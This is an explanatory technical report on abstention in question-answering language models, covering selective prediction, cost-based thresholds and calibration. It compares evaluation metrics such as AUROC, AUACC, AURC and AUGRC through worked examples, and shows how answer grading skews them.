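# Abstention in question-answering language models: selective prediction, AUROC and AUACC

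## What it means for a question-answering model to abstain

A question-answering language model abstains when it returns no answer, or returns "I don't know", instead of an answer that is likely to be wrong. Language models write fluently even when their answers are wrong, so readers usually cannot tell a correct answer from an invented one by its wording. A system that abstains gives each answer a score that roughly measures how reliable it is, and withholds answers with low scores.

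Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, illustrate abstention with a trivia question about which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting. OPT-2.7B, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, answered "Vitamin C". The right answer is vitamin K, and someone who relied on the reply might take the wrong medicine. If the system had given "Vitamin C" a low score, it could have replied "I don't know" or passed the question to a person. Abstaining would not have improved the model's knowledge of vitamins, but it would have kept the user from being misled.

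### The selective predictor

Researchers call a question-answering system that can abstain a selective predictor. An answering model produces a candidate answer to a question x, and a selection score g(x) ranks candidates by how trustworthy they are. The system returns the candidate if g(x) is at least a threshold t, and abstains otherwise. The score might be, for example, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, or the output of a second model that checks the first.

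Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong, so the two add up to 1. Abstentions lower coverage but are not counted in selective accuracy or selective risk.

Suppose a system has drafted answers to ten questions, with selection scores of 0.96, 0.93, 0.89, 0.81, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.41, 0.28 and 0.15. The answers scored 0.72, 0.41, 0.28 and 0.15 are wrong, and the other six are right.

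| Threshold t | Answers returned | Of these, right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 7 | 6 | 70% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.50 removes three answers, all wrong, and increases selective accuracy from 60% to 86%. Raising it again to 0.70 removes two right answers but keeps the wrong one scored 0.72, so selective accuracy falls to 80%. A higher threshold can never raise coverage, and whether it raises accuracy depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.97, the system would make no errors on these ten questions because it would answer none of them. An accuracy figure for a system that abstains therefore means little without the coverage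 at which it was reached. Researchers often summarise the whole range of thresholds in a single number such as AUACC, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

### What a wrong answer costs

Where should the threshold sit? If one can put a price on errors, the answer follows from a line of algebra. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points, and abstaining earn 0. If the candidate answer has probability p of being right, then returning it earns on average

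p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when p > L/(1 + L). When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9.

Take the ten scores above as probabilities. With L = 1, answering everything earns 6 − 4 = 2 points, and answering only above 0.5 earns 5. With L = 3, answering everything loses 6 points, while the rule earns 4. With L = 9 the gap is wider still, a loss of 30 against a gain of 2. (In that last case a threshold of 0.75 would have earned 4, because the answers at 0.89 and 0.81 happened to be right. The rule maximises the average over many questions, and at those odds both answers were bad bets.)

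The rule goes back to Chow, who set up the problem for machines that read printed characters, assigning separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions (Chow, 1957). His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and related the system's error rate to its rejection rate. Later authors usually write the rule in terms of losses. The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount for abstaining. The system abstains when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss for abstaining. Setting the loss for abstaining to 1/(1 + L) gives the rule above.

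The derivation assumes that the system knows the true p, but in practice it has only an estimate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on remote-sensing images. Their method cannot be applied directly to free-form answers, which do not fall into a few classes. Estimation errors still matter there, because a threshold of 0.9 on a language model's score implements L = 9 only if answers that score 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

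The penalty for abstaining can also be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of weighing a driving error against an autopilot handing control back to the driver. One can instead fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations have the same kind of solution: compute the expected loss on each input, answer if it is below a cutoff, abstain if it is above, and choose at random if it equals the cutoff. Only the method for finding the cutoff differs. Their proof assumes a finite set of labels and a known probability distribution, neither of which is available for a language model, but it explains why a score with a threshold serves users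 with different aims.

### Refusals, unanswerable questions and calibration

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" more broadly than this report does, to mean any refusal to answer a query. It distinguishes three reasons for refusing: the query cannot be answered, the model is not confident enough in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values. Selective prediction deals with the second, which should be kept separate from the other two because they need different remedies.

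A model may decline a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, an example from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), even if it could give accurate instructions. A high probability of being right is no reason to answer such a request, and if anything it makes the answer more dangerous, so no value of L in the cost rule captures the decision. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) finds that the right measure of uncertainty can help screen out unsafe answers as well as wrong ones, but an uncertainty score cannot screen out a harmful answer about which the model is certain.

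Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals can look the same, since both may read "I can't answer that", but they are partly separate inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared them on 213 sets of four contrasting prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They found that the two share an internal signal for refusing and differ mainly in the upper layers of the network, where knowledge-based refusals line up with representations of uncertainty and safety-based refusals with representations of safety and policy. Measuring abstention by counting refusals in a model's output therefore risks mixing the two.

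Some questions have no answer. Itai and colleagues give the example "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which asks about an invented novel. They classify it under the limits of the model's knowledge, which is defensible because the model has no information about the book. But the difference from the vitamin question matters when building a system, because a better model would answer the vitamin question correctly but still could not name the author of a nonexistent novel. Other questions are underspecified. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes answerable once the user specifies the 2006 film. A detector for both kinds of defect can work from the question alone, before the model produces an answer, whereas a selection score rates a particular answer. Ideally the score would be low for any author's name offered for *Starlight Reverie*, so the two mechanisms overlap, but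 success at one does not establish success at the other.

Of these notions, calibration is the easiest to confuse with how well a score selects answers. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct answers, so that 60% of answers scored 0.6 are correct. In the earlier example, six of the ten answers are correct, so giving every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. But this score is useless for abstention because it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Every threshold up to 0.6 returns all ten answers, and every threshold above it returns none.

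Scores can also rank answers well but be badly calibrated. Dividing each of the original ten scores by 100, so that 0.96 becomes 0.0096, leaves their order unchanged, and dividing the threshold by 100 as well reproduces every row of the table. But the new scores are far too low as probabilities, and applying the cost rule to them with L = 1 would withhold every answer. Ranking determines which trade-offs between coverage and accuracy are available. Calibration is needed to set the threshold directly from the costs instead of finding it by trial on questions with known answers.

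A trained model can abstain at almost exactly the right overall rate and still make many wrong decisions about individual questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned from explanations that a larger model had written. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could in fact solve 81.8% (at least one correct result in five attempts). But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct. Random guessing at the same overall rate would have been correct about 71% of the time, so the model had learned something about which problems were hard, but always choosing "solve" would still have done better, at 81.8%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model received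 a reward for each correct decision, raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

### From fixed classes to free-form answers

For its first decades, research on abstention dealt with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the name selective classification for "classification with a reject option" and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They asked how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. If some rule in a known, finite collection labels every case correctly, a learner can avoid all errors by answering only where all the rules that fit its training examples agree. The share of cases it must reject shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. This guarantee breaks down for infinite collections. Even with simple linear classifiers, a learner that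 allows no errors must reject everything under some data distributions. Requiring very low risk may therefore eliminate most of the coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. They added a threshold to trained image classifiers and a procedure that bounds the error rate with a chosen probability. Their simplest score was the largest class probability from the network's final layer. They remark that the score need not be a true probability, since a coherent ranking is enough. The choice of score still made a large difference. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the largest-probability score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. Another score, which measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, gave more than 20% for the same classifier and coverage.

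A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its final layer gives probabilities only for the next token, not for whole answers. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a probability for the whole string, but this product shrinks with length. Three tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.73 and ten come to 0.35, though the model's confidence was the same at every step. One can correct for length, but it is harder to correct for the many ways to word the same answer. Suppose the model gives 0.35 to "Vitamin K", 0.25 to "K" and 0.15 to "It is vitamin K". These correct strings total 0.75, but none exceeds 0.35, so a wrong answer to another question, such as a date with only one natural wording, could rank higher with 0.5.

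The set of possible answers is infinite, as Chen and colleagues point out, so one cannot list and compare them all. Further training on correct answers raises the probability of the reference answer, but some wrong answers may remain likely too. Their method, ASPIRE, therefore trains the model separately to judge its own answers. Someone also has to decide what counts as a right answer, such as whether "K" matches the reference answer "Vitamin K".

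Most of the evidence on abstention in question answering comes from a few datasets of questions with short answers. CoQA has more than 127,000 questions from about 8,000 conversations, each about a supplied passage. SQuAD 1.1 has about 100,000 questions, each answered by a span of text in a supplied Wikipedia passage. TriviaQA has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. It includes supporting documents, but Chen and colleagues withhold them so that the model must answer from memory. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page that experimenters may supply or leave out.

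Without any tuning, OPT-2.7B correctly answered 61% of CoQA questions, 36% of SQuAD questions and 21% of TriviaQA questions, by Chen and colleagues' grading. Having a passage to read evidently does not guarantee a correct answer. A system that used this model and never abstained would answer almost four in five TriviaQA questions incorrectly.

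## Measuring abstention with AUROC and AUACC

To compare two systems that can abstain, researchers either pick one point on each accuracy-coverage curve or summarize each whole curve as a single number. Chen and colleagues report two such numbers, AUROC and AUACC. AUROC measures how well the selection score separates right answers from wrong ones, and AUACC measures how accurate the system is across all levels of coverage. Both are calculated with the same short procedure, but they can rank two systems differently.

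### The procedure

The evaluator has the answering model answer every question in a test set, with abstention switched off, and grades each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Grading free-form text is error-prone, and any mistakes carry over into the metrics. The evaluator then sorts the answers by selection score, highest first. The metrics depend only on the grades and their order.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one lowers the threshold step by step and plots the share of right answers returned against the share of wrong answers returned. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so one can skip the plot and count pairs. With R right answers and W wrong ones,

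AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W).

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one gives 1. AUROC is undefined if the model got everything right or everything wrong, because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare.

For AUACC, let y₁ be the grade of the most confident answer, y₂ the grade of the next, and so on down to yₙ. A system that returns only its k most confident answers has coverage k/n and selective accuracy

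A(k) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k.

AUACC is the average of this over all coverage levels:

AUACC = (A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n)) / n.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk 1 − A(k) in the same way. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, AURC = 1 − AUACC, so either value can be calculated from the other. Lower AURC is better.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses this formula for AURC, but it also gives a grade of 1 for abstaining in the test conditions where abstention is correct. An AURC computed that way is not comparable with one that counts only right answers.

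### Two systems compared

Suppose Systems A and B each answer ten questions. System A gets six right, like the system in the earlier threshold table, but its errors are in different places. System B gets eight right.

| Answers returned | Coverage | A: grade of last answer added | A: selective accuracy | B: grade of last answer added | B: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
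| 2 | 20% | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 7 | 70% | 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.800 |

System A's four wrong answers have 2, 5, 6 and 6 right answers ranked above them. That makes 19 of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 19/24 = 0.79. System B's two wrong answers have 3 and 5 right answers ranked above them, which makes 8 of 16 pairs and an AUROC of 0.50. By this measure, B's selection score is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

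AUACC gives the opposite ranking. Averaging the accuracy columns gives 0.778 for A and 0.843 for B. B scores higher because it answers more questions correctly in the first place.

Random ordering shows this dependence. When a system's answers are in random order, the top k are a random sample, so their expected accuracy equals the system's overall accuracy at every k. A random confidence score therefore has an expected AUACC of 0.60 for System A and 0.80 for System B. A score that ranked all the right answers first would give A an AUACC of 0.887 and B one of 0.969. Even with this perfect ranking, A's AUACC would be only 0.044 higher than B's actual AUACC.

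The two accuracy columns in the table are identical from 40% to 80% coverage, so B offers no advantage to someone who already knows the system must answer roughly that often. B's whole advantage comes from 30%, 90% and 100% coverage.

### How base accuracy shows up in published results

The same effect is large in real data. Chen and colleagues tested ASPIRE on a version of OPT-2.7B tuned to each dataset. The table below compares their results with the values that random and perfect orderings of the same answers would give. The perfect AUACC depends only on the accuracy a. With a perfect ordering, selective accuracy is 1 until coverage reaches a, and a/c at any larger coverage c, so its average over all coverage levels is a(1 − ln a) on a large test set.

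| Dataset | AUROC | AUACC with random order (= accuracy) | AUACC of ASPIRE | AUACC with perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 80.3% | 80.5% | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| TriviaQA | 84.4% | 29.2% | 55.1% | 65.2% |
| SQuAD | 82.6% | 83.3% | 94.7% | 98.5% |

TriviaQA has the best AUROC of the three datasets and by far the worst AUACC. The selection score separates correct answers from incorrect ones well there, but the model answers fewer than a third of the questions correctly, so no ordering could raise the AUACC above about 65%.

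The reverse case appears on CoQA. Chen and colleagues asked the tuned model whether its answers were correct, without training it to judge them. The resulting score had an AUROC of 50.8%, close to random, but an AUACC of 81.3%. A score computed from several answers sampled from the untuned model had a much higher AUROC, 71.0%, but a lower AUACC, 76.3%. Someone who read only the AUACC column might conclude that the near-random score was better.

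It is reasonable for AUACC to reward a more accurate model, because users care whether the answers they receive are right. But a gain in AUACC is evidence of a better selection score only if the two scores being compared rank the same set of answers.

That condition can fail unnoticed, because changing how a model is asked for its confidence may also change its answers. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, sort tissue images into nine classes. Asking for a probability for all nine classes, instead of a ranked top three, lowered its accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on one image set and 13.4 on another. They therefore compared each score with the random-order value for its own predictions. The same arithmetic applies to question answering.

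### Ties, missing scores and the ends of the curve

Sorting is ambiguous when several answers share a score, which is common when the model states its confidence in words or round numbers. The single stated confidence in the MedGemma experiment took only four distinct values. AUROC counts each tied pair as one half. AUACC needs a further rule for tied answers, because A(k) depends on their order.

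Suppose System A's second, third and fourth answers (right, wrong, right) had the same score. Its AUACC would be 0.811, 0.778 or 0.728, depending on their order in the data file. Franc and colleagues break ties by position in the file. This is harmless when ties are rare, but with many ties, a file that happens to list the easy questions first would make a useless score look good.

A fairer rule, used for image classifiers in *ShiftGuard* (2026), takes the expected value over all orders within a tied group. If a answers precede the group, c of them right, and the group has m answers, r of them right, then after j answers from the group the expected selective accuracy is

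(c + j × r/m) / (a + j).

For the three tied answers above, this gives an AUACC of 0.773. Sinhal and colleagues approximate the same quantity by shuffling the tied answers 200 times and averaging. A deployed threshold returns either all the answers in a tied group or none of them, so no one can choose the points inside the group without adding a random draw.

Some answers may have no score, for instance because the model did not give its confidence in a form that the evaluator's program could read. Leaving these answers out makes the system look better than it is. Sinhal and colleagues rank them last and count them as errors, but this can also inflate the score. About 7.6% of MedGemma's replies in the nine-class format were unreadable, and ranking those last accounted for all of the format's measurable benefit.

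Papers also differ in how they compute the area. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies models that check scientific claims, defines AURC as an integral over coverage and approximates it by joining the measured points with straight lines. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does the same from coverage 1/n to 1, then divides by the width of that range. This method changes System A's AUACC only from 0.778 to 0.776, but the difference can reach several points when there are very few questions and an error is near the top of the confidence ranking.

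Stopping the curve early causes a bigger problem. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about a yes-or-no flag that accepted 221 of 300 chains of reasoning. One published figure seemed to end the area at the flag's coverage of 73.7%, but another was hard to reconcile with that. The reproduction therefore had to compute the area both ways, and neither calculation supported the original claim that the flag beat all the alternatives that need little computation.

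### The weight of confident errors

If System A's first wrong answer moves from rank 3 to the top, the order becomes 0,1,1,1,1,1,0,1,0,0 and accuracy is still 60%. Two right answers are now below a wrong one they were above before, so AUROC falls from 19/24 (0.79) to 17/24 (0.71). AUACC falls from 0.778 to 0.628, close to the 0.60 of a random order, although the other nine answers are still in the same sensible order.

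The reason is that a wrong answer lowers the accuracy at every coverage level from its own rank onwards, and at low coverage it shares the average with very few others. A wrong answer at rank t adds

(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)

to AURC. With ten questions, that is 0.293 at rank 1, 0.143 at rank 3 and 0.010 at rank 10. The most confident error costs 29 times as much as the least confident one.

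*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the form AURC takes with an unlimited supply of questions. If G is the share of answers with a score no higher than a given answer's, an error on that answer has weight −ln(1 − G). The weights average 1. An error at the median score has weight 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99.9th percentile 6.9. AURC is thus a weighted error rate in which errors among roughly the top 37% of answers by score have weights above 1 and the rest have weights below 1.

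In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weighting a defect. They want a summary metric to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves while the other stays fixed, and they measure ranking by pairs, as AUROC does. AURC fails this test. The orders 1,0,1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0 and 1,1,1,1,0,0,1,0,1,0 both have an accuracy of 0.60 and an AUROC of 19/24, like System A, but their AUACC values are 0.742 and 0.807.

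AURC can even rank a system as better when its accuracy and AUROC are both worse. Suppose System C has the order 1,1,1,0,0,0,0,1,1,0. It gets five answers right, and its AUROC is 0.68. The altered System A, with the error at the top, gets six right, and its AUROC is 0.71. Yet C has the higher AUACC, 0.683 against 0.628.

Franc and colleagues point out that AURC estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. C is the better system for someone who will answer only the safest 30% of questions, since it makes no errors there. But few people choose their coverage at random. A company that wants its system to answer most questions will seldom care what happens at 10% coverage, which counts for as much in the average as 90% does.

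### The generalized risk of Traub and colleagues

Traub and colleagues propose fixing selective risk by changing its denominator. Their generalized risk is the number of wrong answers returned divided by the number of all questions, including those on which the system abstained, rather than by the number of answers returned. It is the probability that the system returns a wrong answer to an incoming question. At low coverage it is necessarily small, because the system returns few answers.

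Averaging the generalized risk over coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It runs from 0 to ½, and lower is better. Each error now counts in proportion to how early it comes in the ranking, so moving an error up by one place costs the same anywhere in the list. For right/wrong grading it depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

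For two answers drawn at random, AUGRC is half the probability that either both are wrong, or only one is wrong and it ranks above the correct one. The last term in the formula is the value AUGRC would have under perfect ranking, and the term before it is the amount that imperfect ranking adds.

For System A, AUGRC is 5/24 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4²/2 = 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. For System B, it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2²/2 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

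| Order of grades | Accuracy | AUROC | AUACC (higher is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,1,0,1,1,1,0,1,0,0 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.778 | 0.130 |
| A with an error moved to the top: 0,1,1,1,1,1,0,1,0,0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.628 | 0.150 |
| B: 1,1,1,0,1,1,0,1,1,1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.843 | 0.100 |
| C: 1,1,1,0,0,0,0,1,1,0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.683 | 0.205 |

(Someone who simply averages A's ten generalized risks will get 0.15, not 0.13. The formula corresponds to joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero coverage.)

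The altered System A now beats C, as it should given its higher accuracy and AUROC. B still beats A, even though B's score ranks at random. AUGRC removes the extra weight on confident errors but deliberately keeps the influence of base accuracy, because Traub and colleagues value avoiding a mistake as much as catching one with the score.

To test whether the choice of metric matters in practice, they ranked 13 selection scores on six image-classification datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. To check that this was not chance, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, and the order was stable under either metric.

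Some of the changes in rank reflect small differences in AUGRC. On the BREEDS dataset, one score dropped from third place to seventh, but its AUGRC was 0.00689, compared with 0.00686 for fourth place. Another score rose from seventh to second there with an AUGRC of 0.00633, a clearer lead of about 0.0005 over those two.

An example from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, shows how the disagreement arises. One system had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors, all among its most confident 27% of predictions, raised its risk at low coverage. The photographs behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. If this pattern is common, AURC gives the most weight to the errors that are most likely to be labelling mistakes. Traub and colleagues tested no language models, but reference answers in question-answering datasets can be wrong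 too.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) explains that when two scores rank the same answers, accuracy is fixed and AUGRC is a linear function of AUROC. The two metrics then order the scores identically, so AUGRC can't serve as an independent check on AUROC. AUGRC is useful for comparing systems whose accuracies differ, and anyone can compute it from a published accuracy and AUROC. For ASPIRE with OPT-2.7B, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.050 on CoQA, 0.283 on TriviaQA and 0.038 on SQuAD.

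### Excess AURC

Excess AURC is another way to correct for base accuracy. It is a system's AURC minus the AURC it would have if it ranked all its right answers above all its wrong ones. This equals the AUACC under that perfect ranking minus the system's actual AUACC. In the example, it is 0.887 − 0.778 = 0.109 for System A and 0.969 − 0.843 = 0.126 for System B. Lower is better, so A is now ahead, consistent with its better ranking. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports excess AURC alongside AUROC for language models that invent facts.

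However, the subtraction doesn't completely remove the effect of accuracy. With a random order, A's expected excess would be 0.887 − 0.600 = 0.287 and B's would be 0.969 − 0.800 = 0.169. The same uninformative confidence score looks much better on B, the more accurate model, because the gap between random and perfect ordering is smaller there. Comparing excess AURC across models of different accuracy can therefore mislead in much the same way as comparing AUACC.

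Sinhal and colleagues split the area under the accuracy-coverage curve into a floor (random order), a ceiling (perfect order) and a ranking efficiency, which is the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that the area covers. System A's efficiency is (0.778 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600) = 0.62, and System B's is 0.25. B's efficiency is above zero despite an AUROC of exactly 0.50 because its three most confident answers are right, and rescaling doesn't remove the extra weight that AUACC gives to the top of the list. AUROC remains the cleaner choice for a pure measure of ranking that treats all pairs alike.

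None of these quantities accounts for how harmful an error is. A wrong release date and a wrong vitamin for a patient are both graded 0. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while one system's errors are far more harmful. The system with the lower AURC can even give less useful answers.

### A single point on the curve

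People who deploy a system usually need a minimum accuracy, such as 80% of the returned answers being right. They can then find the largest coverage at which the system meets that requirement. With a requirement of 80%, System A can answer 60% of the questions and System B can answer all of them. With a requirement of 90%, System A can answer 20% and System B can answer 30%.

One should read the curve from the right to find the largest coverage that meets the required accuracy, because selective accuracy can fall and then recover. System A falls below 80% after its third answer but is back at 80% after its fifth. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is much less sensitive than AUACC to an isolated confident error. Moving A's incorrect third answer to the top of the confidence ranking lowers its AUACC by 0.15 but leaves its coverage at 80% accuracy unchanged, at 60%. At a required accuracy of 90%,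 however, the altered system cannot answer any questions.

The converse metric is selective accuracy at a fixed coverage, which suits a team that can have people review, say, half of all questions. *ShiftGuard* reports risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside the area. At 50% coverage, Systems A and B both have 80% selective accuracy, despite their different AUROC and AUACC values.

Comparing two methods over the whole curve can give a different winner than comparing them at a single setting. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes an image-classification policy that had the better area because it did better at 50–70% coverage, but it did worse at 80%, the chosen setting. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score had the higher AUROC while the other led by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% setting, although there was too little data to confirm that gap.

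A single point is also easier to get wrong. Choosing the threshold on the same questions used to report the result tends to make the reported coverage too high. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, reports coverage at a target risk and then checks on held-out data that the actual risk stayed within the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* measures the average gap between the target risk and the actual risk.

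### How far to trust an estimate

The AURC computed on a test set estimates the system's AURC on all questions of that kind. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual formula is biased in general, but that it approaches the true value as the number of questions n grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces that bound by a factor of about 7, compared with a factor of 10 for the error of an ordinary average.

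Experiments confirmed the trend by comparing AURC on batches of 8 to 1,024 test examples with AURC on the full test set. The data were photographs and product reviews with star ratings, so the size of the error may differ for free-form answers.

The few answers at the top of the ranking strongly affect AUACC. On a test set of 1,000 questions, wrong answers at ranks 1 and 2 together lower AUACC by 1.4 points. That equals ASPIRE's gain on CoQA over the best competing score for the same model, from 91.2% to 92.6%. A difference of this size needs either a large test set or an estimate of its uncertainty.

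To get such an estimate, one can repeatedly draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the metric each time. If both systems answered the same questions, each draw should use the same questions for both, so luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out. Sinhal and colleagues did this 10,000 times per comparison and broke ties afresh in each draw. Pooling data carries a separate risk. In the Pap smear study, merging predictions from five separately calibrated models could give an AURC quite different from the average of the five. The same can happen if one merges question sets on which a score of 0.8 means different things.

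Zhou and colleagues also compared AURC with SELE, a substitute that takes less computation and that Franc and colleagues had designed for training selection scores. When there are no ties, AURC always lies between SELE and twice SELE. For System A, SELE is 0.15 and AURC is 0.222. Zhou and colleagues found that SELE underestimates AURC and doesn't reliably get closer with more data. This is because SELE divides the errors at each coverage by all n questions, which makes it the plain average of the generalized risk, and so almost the same measure as AUGRC. Zhou and colleagues, and later *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), write AURC as a weighted sum of errors, which can also be used for training.

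### Which metric for which question

| What the reader wants to know | Metric | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score place right answers above wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| How accurate are the returned answers, averaged over all coverage levels? | AUACC, or 1 − AURC | 0.778 | 0.843 |
| How often does a wrong answer slip through, counting all questions and averaging over coverage? | AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.10 |
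| How much would a perfect ordering of the same answers improve the area? | Excess AURC | 0.109 | 0.126 |
| How much of the way from random to perfect ordering has the score come? | Ranking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| How many questions can the system answer if 80% of its answers must be right? | Coverage at fixed accuracy | 60% | 100% |
| How accurate is the system if it answers half the questions? | Selective accuracy at fixed coverage | 80% | 80% |
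| Does a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of being right? | Calibration | needs the scores themselves | needs the scores themselves |

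## How the grading of answers affects the measurements

A single grading mistake can change AUROC and AUACC a lot. Suppose System A's confident error, the third of its ten answers, was in fact correct and the grader failed to recognise it. Correcting that grade raises AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95 and AUACC from 0.778 to 0.921, though the model and its selection score have not changed.

People are the most reliable graders, but they are expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, 61 of which graded answers automatically. Only 14 of those 61 checked the automatic grades against human ones.

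### Three ways to grade an answer

Exact match counts an answer as right if it is identical to one in a list of accepted answers, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. A looser version, which *Judging the Judges* (2024) calls "contains", only requires an accepted answer to appear somewhere in the response. This allows extra words, but it would also count "not vitamin K but vitamin C" as right when the accepted answer is vitamin K.

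Rouge-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the answer counts as right if F1 reaches a chosen cut-off. Chen and colleagues grade ASPIRE's answers with Rouge-L and a cut-off too.

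Take the vitamin question again, with "Vitamin K" as the only accepted answer.

| Answer | Actually right? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Rouge-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K | yes | right | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| The vitamin that helps regulate blood clotting is vitamin K | yes | wrong | 2/10 | 2/2 | 0.33 |
| Vitamin C | no | wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Vitamin A, C, D or K | no | wrong | 2/6 | 2/2 | 0.50 |

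The wordy correct answer has a lower F1 than the wrong answer "Vitamin C", so no F1 cut-off grades both correctly. A cut-off of 0.3 accepts all four answers, 0.4 accepts both wrong answers but rejects the wordy correct one, and 0.6 accepts only the first answer. Grading by recall alone, with a cut-off of 1, accepts the wordy answer and rejects "Vitamin C", but it also accepts the last answer, which only lists candidates.

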